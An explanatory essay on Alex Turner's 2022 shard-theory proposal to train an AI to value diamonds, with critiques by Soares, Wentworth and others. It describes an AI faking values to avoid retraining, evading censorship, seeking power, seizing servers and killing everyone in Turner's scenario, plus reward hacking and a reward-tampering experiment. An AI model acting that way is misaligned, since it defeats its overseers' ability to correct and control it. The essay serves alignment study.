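# Alex Turner's 2022 proposal to align AI by shaping its values with a training curriculum

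## How shard theory says reward shapes values

In October 2022 Alex Turner, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way to train an AI to care about diamonds and keep caring about them after it becomes highly intelligent. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its designers intend. Diamonds stand in for whatever the designers might want, which avoids the debate over what humans value. The training would count as a success even if the AI killed everyone, provided it made a great many diamonds. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells a story of how this training might go, using deliberately simple methods. The trainers reward the AI when it comes near a diamond, and they choose its tasks and their order. Unusually, the story doesn't rely on a scoring rule that even a superintelligence could not cheat. Many people thinking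 about AI risk assumed that a safe AI needs such a rule, but nobody knew how to write one. Turner offered the story as a template with many invented details, and thought language models were a more likely route to human-level AI than the robot it describes.

The proposal is based on shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. Shard theory is an account of how learning systems come to value things, and it starts with what reward does to a neural network.

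In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes as a result. The agent's neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, takes in a situation and puts out a probability for each possible action. The policy gradient is a family of methods for adjusting those weights. In the simplest member of the family, REINFORCE, one update looks like this:

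change in weights = learning rate × reward × ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here π(action | situation) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction, and a reward of zero doesn't change them. Suppose a robot approaches an object half the time, a single weight controls the choice, and the learning rate is 0.1. One reward of 1 for approaching raises the probability of approaching next time from 50% to about 51%, and thousands of such updates make approaching a habit.

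In this formula the reward only scales the update, so the network can learn from it without receiving it as input, predicting it or representing it.

### Outer and inner alignment

A popular way to divide the alignment problem treats the reward function, the rule that scores behaviour, as a statement of what the designers want. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner quotes alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's definitions of the two parts. Outer alignment means finding a reward function such that a model optimizing for it would be desirable, and inner alignment means producing a model that does optimize for it.

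Turner thinks each half may be harder than the original problem. An AI that had fully adopted the objective "how many diamonds would a very smart person expect from this plan?" would care about the person's estimate, so it would prefer a plan that fooled the person into a huge estimate while producing no diamonds. Turner was 95% confident that objectives of this sort have such flaws, because the space of possible plans is exponentially large and a superintelligence would be searching it. The designers would therefore need robust grading, a scoring rule that never overrates any plan the AI could think of. Nobody has such a rule, even for a task as small as copying a single strawberry and then stopping.

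Turner drops the requirement that the reward describe the goal. Reward shapes a network's habits of thought, and it can instill a motivation without resembling it. The designers' task is then to work out which rewards, in which situations and in what order, would produce the motivation they want. Turner calls that choice a reinforcement schedule. His precedent is human development. On his account, human values are themselves inner alignment failures, because the brain's reward circuitry trained people and they came to care about things like dogs instead of about the circuitry. Insisting on solving both outer and inner alignment therefore rules out the only process known to have produced human-compatible values.

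According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), Hubinger replies that even if no agent ever maximizes its reward, a reward function that would be safe to maximize should hold up better as systems grow and exploit its flaws more. This is a good reason to prefer a better reward function where one is available, but it doesn't show that training needs a perfect one, which is the claim Turner disputes.

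### Why a trained agent need not want reward

Turner made the underlying argument earlier in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The post disputes the belief that a clever enough agent trained on reward will want reward, and would rather seize the button that dispenses it than do its job. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses "reward but no task completion" over "task completion but no reward". For example, if the task involves pizza, a reward optimizer would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

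In Turner's example, someone goes out for pizza with friends after work and takes a bite. The taste releases reward in the brain, which triggers credit assignment, the process that identifies which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. The person had been thinking something like "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", so they become a little more inclined towards pizza and friends. If they had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", they would have become a little more of a reward seeker. Reward optimizers are therefore possible, but the most direct way to get one is to start with an agent that already thinks about reward.

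Turner gives two answers to the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward. First, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things, so selecting for something does not in general produce agents that want it. Second, selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours a liking for red objects as much as a liking for reward. The second answer also implies a problem for the trainers, who can be no more sure that the agent will value the goal they had in mind than that it will value red objects.

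Some theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that these theorems assume a kind of exploration no real agent does. A person can go through life without trying cocaine, however rewarding it would be, and a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner corrected one point in November 2022. The post originally said that in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this claim as untrue in general, and the post now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The pizza example therefore applies somewhat less strictly. The agent's thoughts at the time are a clue to which computations the update will strengthen, but an update can also create new ones.

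### From a friend's smile to a shard

*The shard theory of human values*, a September 2022 essay by Pope and Turner, applies this reasoning to people. It assumes that the local wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, that the brain constantly learns by predicting what it will experience next, and that inborn circuits provide reward. Under these assumptions, the brain learns a model of the world through prediction and acquires values through reward. Genes cannot install a fondness for a particular friend, because they don't determine where in the brain the concept of that friend will form.

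*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates when they see a friend smile. Credit assignment identifies the thoughts that led to this reward, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, then strengthens and generalizes them. This forms a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. It is strongest in situations similar to those in which the rewards occurred, which Pope and Turner use to explain why people make plans more readily with friends they are already sitting with.

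A shard can start as little more than a reflex. As the person gets better at foreseeing consequences, active shards begin to make plans more or less likely according to what those plans would bring about, which Pope and Turner describe as "bidding". The friendship shard favours plans that lead to the friend. It has no particular pull towards a wire that would stimulate the reward centre directly, since thoughts about wires played no part in earning the reward. Someone who foresees that life on the wire would mean less time with the friend has a reason to refuse it. (Pope and Turner tell this part about a baby and its juice, but the reasoning is the same.)

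David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes the aim of shard theory as explaining the systematic relationship between reinforcement schedules and the values that learners end up with. Turner's diamond plan tries to work backwards from a desired value to a schedule that would produce it.

### Which parts of the theory the plan needs

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside the shard theory group, summarized the theory in nine theses. The diamond plan depends on some of them much more than others.

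| Chan's thesis | Does the diamond plan need it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents are well modelled as made of shards | Loosely: it needs learned motives that depend on context |
| 2. Shards care about concepts in the agent's world model, more than about sensations or reward | Yes: the motive has to attach to diamonds |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways shaped by reinforcement learning | Yes, once the AI plans ahead |
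| 4. The reward function is a poor model of what the agent ends up pursuing | Yes: otherwise the AI pursues reward |
| 5. Shards that pursue a goal strategically will take control | Yes, and the diamond shard has to be the one that does |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the network's architecture | Only the first half, itself a disputed empirical claim |
| 7. The reward schedule can reliably shape final values | Yes: the plan is an instance of it |
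| 8. "Goal misgeneralization" is not a problem for alignment | No: one favourable case would do |
| 9. Shard theory is a good model of how humans form values | No, though humans are the main evidence |

The eighth thesis refers to goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. The plan requires only that trainers can use diamond rewards to steer the agent's learning towards diamonds, not that misgeneralization never does harm.

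Critics of the ninth thesis point out that many human values are highly heritable, which fits awkwardly with a theory that says values come mostly from experience. If they are right, the theory could still hold for AI, as Chan allows, because an artificial network starts with far less built in than a baby does. But Turner could no longer cite humans as the one known case in which a process of this kind produced minds that care about things in the world.

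Turner's proposal depends mostly on the seventh thesis. Chan accepts that such a schedule exists but expects it to be very hard to find. His evidence comes from tiny networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Chan trained four of them on identical data with identical settings, varying only the random starting weights. Three settled on four main frequencies and one on three, while an earlier network of the same design had used five. These networks were learning sums, and a difference in frequencies is very different from a difference in values. But even in networks this simple, the training data did not fully determine the internal structure.

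Chan also complained that nobody had a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network. Trainers following the plan would therefore have had no direct way to test whether a diamond shard had formed.

Chan objected to the fourth thesis with an argument that does not depend on shards. As the range of training tasks widens, fewer things correlate with reward in all of them, so training should favour agents that pursue reward itself over agents that pursue an imperfect proxy for it.

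### How far the argument about reward reaches

In September 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* saying that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. These methods adjust behaviour directly from experience, while model-based methods learn to predict outcomes and search those predictions for a good action. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* points to MuZero, a model-based game-playing system that does seem to search for the actions with the highest predicted value.

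Forum critics think the note leaves almost nothing of the post's claim. They say the post covers a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and leaves out humans and language models, which do optimize reward. They add that the claim fails even inside that class, because a model-free method can produce a network that does its own learning from reward. Their example is a machine with two levers, only one of which pays. A simple network is trained with REINFORCE until it always pulls the left lever. If its weights are then frozen and the payout moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling left. A second network has a memory, receives its past payouts as input, and is trained on a machine where the paying lever sometimes changes. When its weights are frozen and the payout moves, it switches levers after perhaps five failures.

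This example shows that policy gradients can produce a network that tracks reward. The update formula doesn't require the network to see the reward, but that is no reassurance once past rewards are among the network's inputs. The example is weaker evidence about reward optimizers as Turner defines them, because pulling the rewarded lever is the task. The network never has to choose between reward and task completion, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it would break into the machine if it could.

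The note limits a prediction about what trained agents will want. It does not affect Turner's other claim, that reward is a signal for updating a network and not a measure of how good an outcome is. Turner had already written in 2022 that the choice of algorithm might matter for the prediction but should not matter for the other claim, provided the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates. The prediction does lose some support. If human brains learn partly by model-based methods, then people, the theory's main evidence, fall outside the setting to which Turner has limited the prediction.

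Turner has since made some concessions about language models. Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) withdraws an argument about timing. In 2022 Turner argued that an agent would form other motives before it knew anything about reward, much as people value their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that the training can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

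The best evidence for Turner's view comes from an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. As Turner concedes, tampering is only one way to pursue reward, and researchers have no reliable test of why a model acted as it did. Language models often cheat, for instance by writing a test's expected answers directly into their code. Turner calls this specification gaming, which means satisfying a task in an unintended way, and says the 2022 post was not about it. A commenter on Turner's 2025 post argues that models such as OpenAI's o3 appear to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what the user intended. The commenter thinks this could become unsafe in more capable systems, for much the same reasons as pure reward optimization.

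The diamond plan is hard to place in this dispute. It trains its agent with a policy gradient, which is well within the limits of Turner's note. But the agent starts as a large pretrained model, and in 2022 Turner had not yet tried to analyse what pretraining a language model changes.

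## Turner's training plan, step by step

Turner's story begins with that pretrained model and ends with an AI that has taken over the world and makes enormous numbers of diamonds. In between, the AI comes to value diamonds while it is simple, and it still values them by the time it understands itself well enough to protect its values.

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* sets a loose standard for success. The AI must make a great many diamonds and defend its production against rival AIs, but it may also care about other things. In December 2022, Turner added a disclaimer that the goal isn't an AI that maximizes diamonds. Turner thinks getting an agent that settles on optimizing one quantity would be extremely hard and "anti-natural".

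Turner claims that some sensible version of the template would work and be easier than the other approaches Turner knew of, but doesn't claim that training would go exactly as described.

### A concept of diamonds before any reward

Training starts with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. Turner imagines a large future model trained this way on data such as text and images, with diamonds appearing more often than usual. To predict well, the model needs concepts, and Turner expects one of them to be close to the human concept of a diamond. His expectation relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learners form the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

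The engineers then give the model a memory and an output that controls a body. They train it to imitate recordings of people acting in a simulation before moving it to a real robot. In some of the recordings, people walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects this to strengthen the model's diamond concept, because the people's choices depended on that concept. After this training, the robot will also sometimes walk up to a diamond unprompted, which gives the later rewards a behavior to reinforce.

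### Rewarding the approach to a diamond

The next step is reinforcement learning with a policy gradient. The robot earns a reward when it goes near a diamond that it can see, so approaching becomes more likely. Turner expects the diamond concept to be involved because the network already represents diamonds and can already make the robot walk to things. Connecting the two into a rule like "if diamond seen, then move towards it" takes only a small change, and he expects the updates to favour simple combinations of concepts the network already has.

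"Go to gems", "go to shiny objects" and "go to objects" would earn the same rewards as "go to diamonds", so the trainers also penalize the robot for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object that isn't a diamond, or some other small object. In an empty scene, the robot receives neither a reward nor a penalty. In the comments on the post, Turner guessed that the whole exercise would take between 50 and 1,000 trials. The trainers could also put a label reading "diamond" under the real diamond to activate the concept more strongly. With good enough tools for reading the network's internal features, they could redesign the scenes until only the diamond feature distinguished the rewarded scenes from the penalized ones.

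A toy calculation, which is not Turner's, shows what the contrast cases do. Suppose the robot's choice depends on three features of a scene: whether it contains a diamond, something shiny, and an object of any kind. Each feature has a weight, and the sum of the weights for the features present sets the probability of approaching through the standard logistic function. All weights start at zero, so the robot approaches everything half the time. It receives a reward or penalty only when it approaches. With a learning rate of 1, the expected REINFORCE update to a weight is

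0.5 (chance of approaching) × reward × 0.5 (gradient of the log-probability) × feature = 0.25 × reward × feature

where the feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. One round of three scenes gives these changes:

| Scene | Reward for approaching | Diamond weight | Shiny weight | Object weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond | +1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Shiny fake | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
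| Chair | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Total | | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Without the fake and the chair, all three weights would rise by 0.25, and the robot would become more likely to approach chairs as well as diamonds. With them, only the diamond weight rises. After one round, the robot is no more likely to approach a real diamond, because the increase in the "diamond" weight and the decrease in the "object" weight cancel out, but its chances of approaching the fake and the chair have each fallen to about 44%. After ten rounds of expected updates, the chances are about 74% for the diamond, 20% for the fake and 16% for the chair. The calculation assumes the robot already has a diamond feature that the fake doesn't activate, which pretraining is supposed to supply.

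Turner wants this stage to come early because a more sophisticated agent could fake the desired values. An AI that cared about shiny objects and understood its training might approach only diamonds, to collect the reward and keep its values unchanged. At this point the robot knows nothing about its training and can't yet carry a plan across many steps. Its behaviour therefore shows its real inclinations, and the updates change those. In the story, a few mistaken rewards do little harm because they weakly reinforce irrelevant habits, such as turning around near walls. The aim is a powerful diamond shard, which need not be the only shard.

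The plan doesn't require anyone to define a diamond or decide how pure one must be. The more strongly a scene matches the AI's concept of a diamond, the harder the shard pushes towards it, so the AI heads for typical diamonds. Turner argues that the AI wouldn't go looking for whatever sets off the concept most strongly, diamond or not, and compares it to someone who wants to spend time with friends. That person doesn't search for a plan that would trick them into rating it as full of friends, because they can foresee that they would end up daydreaming alone. A commenter asked how searching for a trick differs from thinking very hard about which plan looks best, since anyone who considers every possible plan will come across the tricks too. Turner was confident that the two differ, but left the argument to later posts.

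### More diamonds and harder tasks

An AI with this shard might be content with one diamond. Around this point, Turner expects the AI to learn to plan, if it hasn't already learned to from imitation. He also expects the parts of the shard that pursue diamonds more aggressively to earn rewards more often and so grow stronger. The trainers encourage this with lotteries, offering the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They penalize the first choice and reward the second. Because the gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, the AI learns to prefer options with more diamonds on average. This choice alone would equally reward a preference for gambling, so the trainers would also need lotteries in which the certain option is worth more. Turner notes that the lotteries may also create a weak shard that values reward itself.

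The curriculum then gets harder, from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated chess games, to solving real mazes of increasing difficulty. Every task ends with the AI near a diamond and receiving a reward. The AI keeps its memory from one task to the next, and self-supervised learning continues throughout.

When the AI solves a new maze and finds a diamond at the end, it probably knew from the start that the diamond was there. The reward therefore strengthens the diamond shard, and may also create a shard for solving mazes. The next task might strengthen a shard for chess. Diamonds are the one thing present at every reward, so Turner expects the diamond shard to gain the most overall and to become active in most situations.

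The same argument is supposed to protect the concept of a diamond. As the AI learns more about the world, it will form stranger and more advanced concepts, and one of these could replace the diamond concept in guiding its actions. But the diamond shard already leads to actions that earn rewards, and each reward strengthens the concept that the shard uses. Turner calls this "job security" for the concept. A commenter was less sure that this would stop the drift towards alien but more effective concepts, at least until the AI wanted to keep the old one.

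The AI also develops other motives during training. Seeking power is useful in many tasks, so the AI comes to want power for its own sake as well as for the diamonds it brings. It learns to care about human approval, but only weakly, because approval rarely causes the rewards. By the time it could steal diamonds from its trainers, it waits because it is smart enough to see that stealing them would be unwise.

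The curriculum never rewards the AI for making diamonds. One commenter thought the AI would therefore want only to be near them, and might even dislike diamonds that were far away. Turner agreed that the trainers could add diamond-making to the tasks, but expected the AI to make diamonds even if they didn't, just as a person can want enormous solar collectors built around stars without ever having been rewarded for building one. The comparison assumes that the AI has already learned to want diamonds to exist or to belong to it, which is what the commenter doubted.

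Turner also conceded that an AI trained mainly in simulation would probably reach superintelligence sooner with the same amount of computation. Turner meant the story to show that simple rewards could work at all, so he had not tried to make its training plan competitive.

### The AI takes over its own training

From here on the trainers have less and less to do. So far the AI's predictions have been mostly about the outside world, but what it sees next depends on what it does, so understanding its own decisions helps it predict better. Turner's example is someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they imagine walking past the bag on their way out and don't realize that seeing it will make them hungry, they will wrongly predict that they'll leave without eating. The AI similarly learns which shards act in which situations, and then how each round of training changes them. Once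 it sees that self-knowledge is useful for nearly anything it wants, it seeks out more by reading about alignment or recording its own internal activity. If the trainers have censored such material, it gets around the censorship.

An AI that understands value drift, meaning a change in what it cares about, has a reason to prevent it. It predicts that caring less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects plans that would change its values in that way. The AI now has its own alignment problem, because further training keeps strengthening its power-seeking shard relative to the others. An unfamiliar situation might also activate the wrong shards, or one shard might try to rewrite the rest in what Turner calls an "internal coup".

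Turner thinks the AI is much better placed to solve this problem than people are. It can read and edit its own weights, keep backups, and test a training update on a copy of itself before accepting it. It can also set tripwires that restore an earlier version if its values shift. Its successors will be modified versions of a mind it already partly understands, whereas human researchers have to understand a mind unlike their own. Turner adds that if trainers think the AI is on their side but has missed some danger, they can "just tell the AI about that danger". In Turner's scenario, the AI meanwhile takes over server farms and kills everyone, which leaves it free to improve itself without competitors.

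The last step is what Turner calls the values handshake. By now the AI has several diamond shards, for acquiring diamonds, being near them, seeing them and producing them, along with shards for power, reward, games and human approval. These shards can conflict. For example, the AI might go to look at some nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more far away. It could have acquired the distant ones first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards, which would have served every shard at least as well. The AI therefore rewrites itself to remove such conflicts, and its shards settle on one stable set of goals that applies everywhere. The shard for acquiring diamonds has been dominant since the lotteries, so these goals mostly favor acquiring diamonds.

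### What Turner left open

Turner lists five questions that the story doesn't settle:

1. Is the shard theory picture broadly right for AI?
2. How can trainers ensure that the AI forms the concept of a diamond?
3. How can they ensure that a diamond shard forms around it?
4. How can they ensure that the shard generalizes, and connects to the AI's understanding of itself well enough that other shards don't remove it?
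5. How can they avoid a catastrophic change in the AI's values when its picture of itself changes? An AI that thought it was a robot may discover that it is a program spread across a server farm, and it is unclear what wanting to be "near" diamonds would then mean.

Turner regards the first question as empirical and hopes to answer it by looking inside networks. The second and third are about early training, so researchers could study them in models far weaker than the one in the story. This assumes that weak and strong models learn in similar ways. Turner cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that neural networks of different designs learn the examples in standard datasets in much the same order, with the stronger ones going on to learn more. This finding supports the assumption only modestly, because most of those networks were learning to classify images and the pattern disappeared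 on some artificial datasets.

The fourth question seems harder to Turner. Answering it probably requires a better theory of how values form, though researchers might be able to run some checks on weaker models. He expects that the fifth can be settled with more thought and answers to the first four. The plan is therefore most uncertain in its late stages, when the AI would already be dangerous and researchers would learn least from experiments on weaker models.

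Turner expects a story about human values to be harder to tell, but not fundamentally harder. The counterpart of the diamond AI would be an AI that really helps people, among other goals, without perfectly maximizing human values. A commenter suggested replacing "approach diamond" with "satisfy humans". Turner replied that the story would probably go badly as written, because people want an AI to have a range of values and "satisfy humans" would be a bad one to rely on alone. The contrast cases would also be harder to build. Trainers can easily swap a diamond for a sapphire, but to penalize an AI for only seeming to help someone, they have to be able to tell real help from apparent help.

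### The original diamond problem

Turner took the diamonds from an older and stricter problem posed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the theory of alignment. In *Diamond maximizer*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a description of a program that would create about as much diamond as physically possible. The program may run on a computer far larger than anyone could build. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the program's score is the total time carbon atoms spend in that state.

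The exercise removes some difficulties to see which remain. Its goal is precise enough that nobody has to put complex human values into a formula, and it assumes unlimited computing power, so efficiency doesn't matter. The problem is still unsolved, and Yudkowsky takes this to show that alignment is hard for reasons beyond the complexity of what people want.

A remaining difficulty is connecting the goal to whatever model of the world the AI forms. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used diamonds to explain this in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Their goal is stated in terms of atoms, but the AI's model of the world may be an arbitrary computer program, and someone has to specify which parts of that program represent atoms. This is even harder if the model describes quantum physics and the goal assumes an older picture of the atom. MIRI calls this the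 ontology identification problem. Turner's plan has no formula to translate, because the AI's goal is built from its own learned concept. But the difficulty returns in Turner's fifth question, when the AI's model of the world changes and the old concept has to be fitted into the new model.

Shortly before Turner wrote his proposal, Nate Soares of MIRI had made the diamond problem a test for alignment plans. Soares argued that it should be easier than making an AI truthful, because "diamond" is a much simpler concept than "truth", but that "we have basically no idea how to do this". He thought training might produce an AI that builds diamond-like things in many settings, but he expected it to do something else once its abilities increased sharply, much as humans invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for having offspring.

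Soares replied that Turner's post addresses an easier problem. The original problem was to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, because anyone who could do that would have learned how to direct an AI at a chosen goal. Soares says that an AI that makes a little diamond wouldn't solve it. Neither would one that probably makes a decent amount while spending much of its resources on other things, though Soares allows that this would be some progress. Soares doubts that Turner's training would work, and adds that even if it worked a little, nobody would learn from it how to direct an AI at a chosen goal.

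Turner replied that the post never claimed to solve the maximization problem, and that MIRI should not have chosen it. Turner thinks an agent devoted to a single quantity is very unnatural to build. Assuming unlimited computing power makes the problem a worse choice, in Turner's view, because it encourages people to imagine an AI that searches all possible plans for the highest-scoring one, a design Turner considers basically impossible to align. Turner also compares the plan to recommending a deep network for computer vision, which is good advice even though the person giving it can't say how the trained network will recognize a cat.

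Soares is right that Turner's AI would not be a diamond maximizer, and Turner agrees. They disagree about whether a training recipe counts as progress when nobody can fully explain why it works. The comparison with computer vision supports Turner's side only up to a point. Engineers learned to trust deep networks for vision by trying them many times and throwing away the failures, but in Turner's story the AI that emerges from training takes over the world, so the trainers would not get a second try.

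## Would the training instil the intended value?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher known for the natural abstraction hypothesis that Turner relies on, thought most pieces of the diamond story were right but that it had a fatal flaw. Turner's trainers reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other things, so they have to tell the two apart, and they will sometimes make mistakes.

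### Fakes that fool the trainers

Wentworth's argument is mainly about trainers' mistakes that follow a pattern simple enough for the network to learn, rather than random ones. A shard that fits the pattern earns reward whenever the diamond shard does, and also when the trainers give it by mistake. Training should therefore strengthen it more than the diamond shard.

Wentworth's example is a convincing fake diamond. The network may well have a concept that covers both real diamonds and fakes good enough to fool most people, since both end up in the same kinds of jewellery. He thinks this concept is probably at least as natural as "diamond". A similar problem arose in an early experiment on learning from human feedback, where people were supposed to reward a robot for grabbing a ball. The robot learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball, which looked like grabbing it.

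To illustrate the argument, suppose the toy robot from the training plan has a "looks like a diamond" feature instead of "shiny". This feature is present for real diamonds and good fakes. As before, each scene at the start of training changes a weight by 0.25 × reward × feature.

| Scene | Reward for approaching | Diamond weight | Looks-like-a-diamond weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond | +1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
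| Real diamond, but the trainers forget the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake that fools the trainers | +1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Fake that the trainers catch | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Only the fakes separate the two weights, so the lead of "looks like a diamond" over "diamond" grows by

0.25 × (fakes wrongly rewarded − fakes caught and penalized)

Suppose the first batch has ten real diamonds and four fakes. If three of the fakes fool the trainers, the diamond weight rises to 2.5 and the other weight to 3. If the trainers catch three of the four, the weights are 2.5 and 2. Choosing between a perfect fake and a rough diamond that looks like gravel, the robot would lean towards the fake in the first case and the diamond in the second. Adding more real diamonds wouldn't change the gap between the weights, because they raise both equally. As the robot's choices become more settled, the 0.25 change in weight shrinks,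 but the other weight still gains on the diamond weight whenever the trainers miss more fakes than they catch.

Turner's contrast cases are the penalized fakes in this calculation. They help only with fakes that the trainers can recognize.

Wentworth also doubted, in a comment, that rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds would teach it to make them. He would have rewarded the AI for the total amount of diamond in its environment instead. He doubted that the lotteries would fix the problem, since their effect depends on exactly how the AI is "given" the diamonds it wins.

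### Harder tasks and unknown settings

Soares expected problems even if the labels were perfect. If all the training is about diamonds, he argued, the result is an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. If the trainers add tasks that require thinking, the rewards also promote whatever helps the AI think, so it acquires goals such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. He also expected any diamond-related goals to be divided among glittering things, stones cut in a certain style and closeness to diamonds.

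Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, argues in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (January 2023) that the plan leaves its most important choices open. Steiner considers a version aimed at human values. If the training environments are all simple, the AI can do well with habits that have nothing to do with people. If they get hard too quickly, training may fail, or the AI may learn habits that are better than nothing but not the intended ones. Steiner compares this to teaching someone chess by having them repeatedly play Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and rewarding them for each piece they capture. They would learn to win pieces in the short term but still lose the game. There may be a level of difficulty between the extremes at which the AI learns roughly what the trainers want, but nobody knows whether it exists or how to recognize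 it.

The trainers would also have to decide whether the AI should help individuals or groups, over what timescale, whether it should face ethical dilemmas in training, and which answers to reward. Different choices would produce different shards. Steiner also worries about when the AI starts to reflect on its own values. Steiner asks for a curriculum that people have good reason to trust, not necessarily the best one, and suggests starting with video games and simulated robots to study which curricula lead to which behaviour.

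### What Turner and Pope answered

Wentworth's original objection was broader. He expected the AI to end up valuing whatever the labelling process rewards, mistakes included. Pope replied that it is very hard for a learning system to work out the hidden cause of its rewards. People know about their reward circuitry only from neuroscience, and even neuroscientists don't usually make activating it their main aim in life. Turner added that the robot already has a concept of diamonds at this stage but has never seen anyone label anything, so the updates should attach to that concept.

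Wentworth partly accepted this and argued instead from simple patterns of error, which a network can exploit without knowing that trainers exist. Turner asked what would go wrong if the trainers rewarded 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones. Wentworth answered that missed rewards are mostly harmless and that the danger comes from rewarding the wrong thing. The toy calculation supports his answer, since a missed reward does not change the lead.

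Turner still wasn't very worried about fakes. He expected the AI to value both diamonds and things that look like diamonds, and many later rewards to have little to do with looks. For example, the AI might be rewarded for collecting diamonds in a text game. In the toy model, such a game would raise only the diamond weight, and enough of these games would let it catch up. This works only if the network uses the same concept for a diamond in a text game as for a physical one.

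Much of the disagreement is about whether it's enough for the diamond shard to be one of many. Pope expected many shards based on slightly different concepts of a diamond, so the AI might prefer polished stones to giant slabs of pure diamond. Turner welcomed this variety because it raises the chance that at least part of the AI values what the trainers intended. He would also much rather be certain of getting 10% of the reachable universe than have a 20% chance of getting all of it.

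Wentworth doubted that having many shards would help. If all of them are imperfect proxies, he argued, the conditions that break one will probably break many others, and a single bad plan could satisfy them all. He also suspected that training strengthens the best-fitting shards exponentially, so exploiting a handful of labelling mistakes would be enough for a few shards to dominate. Turner guessed that the damage would be roughly proportional to the share of labels that were wrong. He added that if Wentworth was right about exponential strengthening, the proposal would probably fail even with perfect labels. Wentworth later said that his argument didn't depend on this, because long training on varied data or winner-take-all competition between shards could have the same effect. Neither had measurements to settle the question.

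Turner replied to Soares that the curriculum, with its chess games and mazes, does demand thought. The AI would already have human-level skills from imitation, and reinforcement learning could teach it when to use each one. Turner compared this to simple statistical formulas that outperform experts, who know which factors matter but weigh them badly. He was happy for the AI to value understanding the world as well. He also asked why the scattered goals would replace a diamond goal rather than exist alongside it. He called proxies one of his main worries, but "quite surmountable".

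Later developments favour Turner on general intelligence. AI companies now build their most capable models by pretraining them and then applying reinforcement learning to hard tasks. These models provide no evidence about the diamond shard, because they are trained on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which don't involve diamonds.

Turner replied to Steiner that he had already listed many of the same open questions, and that values might form so robustly that the obvious choices would work. Steiner asked how anyone would find that out. Turner agreed that becoming confident would take more evidence, and said only that the plan might work without anyone knowing beforehand that it would. This position is coherent, but it gives trainers no reason to run the plan on a system that could take over the world.

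### Which situations need good feedback

Turner's most important reply is that his proposal doesn't need robust grading, meaning a scoring rule that no imaginable plan could fool. If the robot could imagine a trick that would fool the trainers but never tries it, it gets no reward for the trick and training strengthens nothing. The trainers only have to give good feedback on what happens during training.

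One critic thought it would be useful to list the situations in which the proposed rewards are too high and the behaviour that would exploit them. Turner replied that policy gradients don't intelligently search for ever higher rewards, and that the mistakes the AI exploits depend on what it happens to try.

I find this convincing for mistakes the AI never encounters, and it removes the need for robust grading. But the labels still have to be careful, because the robot in the toy calculation approached all of the fakes and was rewarded for them. A more capable AI also encounters a wider range of situations. A robot that can only walk won't hide a diamond from the system that checks for one, but a more capable robot might, and then the trainers have to reward that correctly too. Wentworth thought a flawless set of labels was at least conceivable for diamonds, but he took it as obvious that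 labellers would make mistakes about human values.

Turner conceded part of this. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* originally said that the presence of a diamond would "perfectly classify" the rewarded and penalized scenes, and now says "strongly distinguish". Turner agreed that trainers might need to be quite skilful with rewards in the situations the AI meets, and became a little more worried about rewarding the wrong behaviour. He also noted, against his own plan, that correct labels are not the same as a good reinforcement schedule, which is one that gets the AI to value diamonds. Even if the trainers never made a mistake, the rewards in the story were probably not the best ones for that.

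### A mouse with two goals

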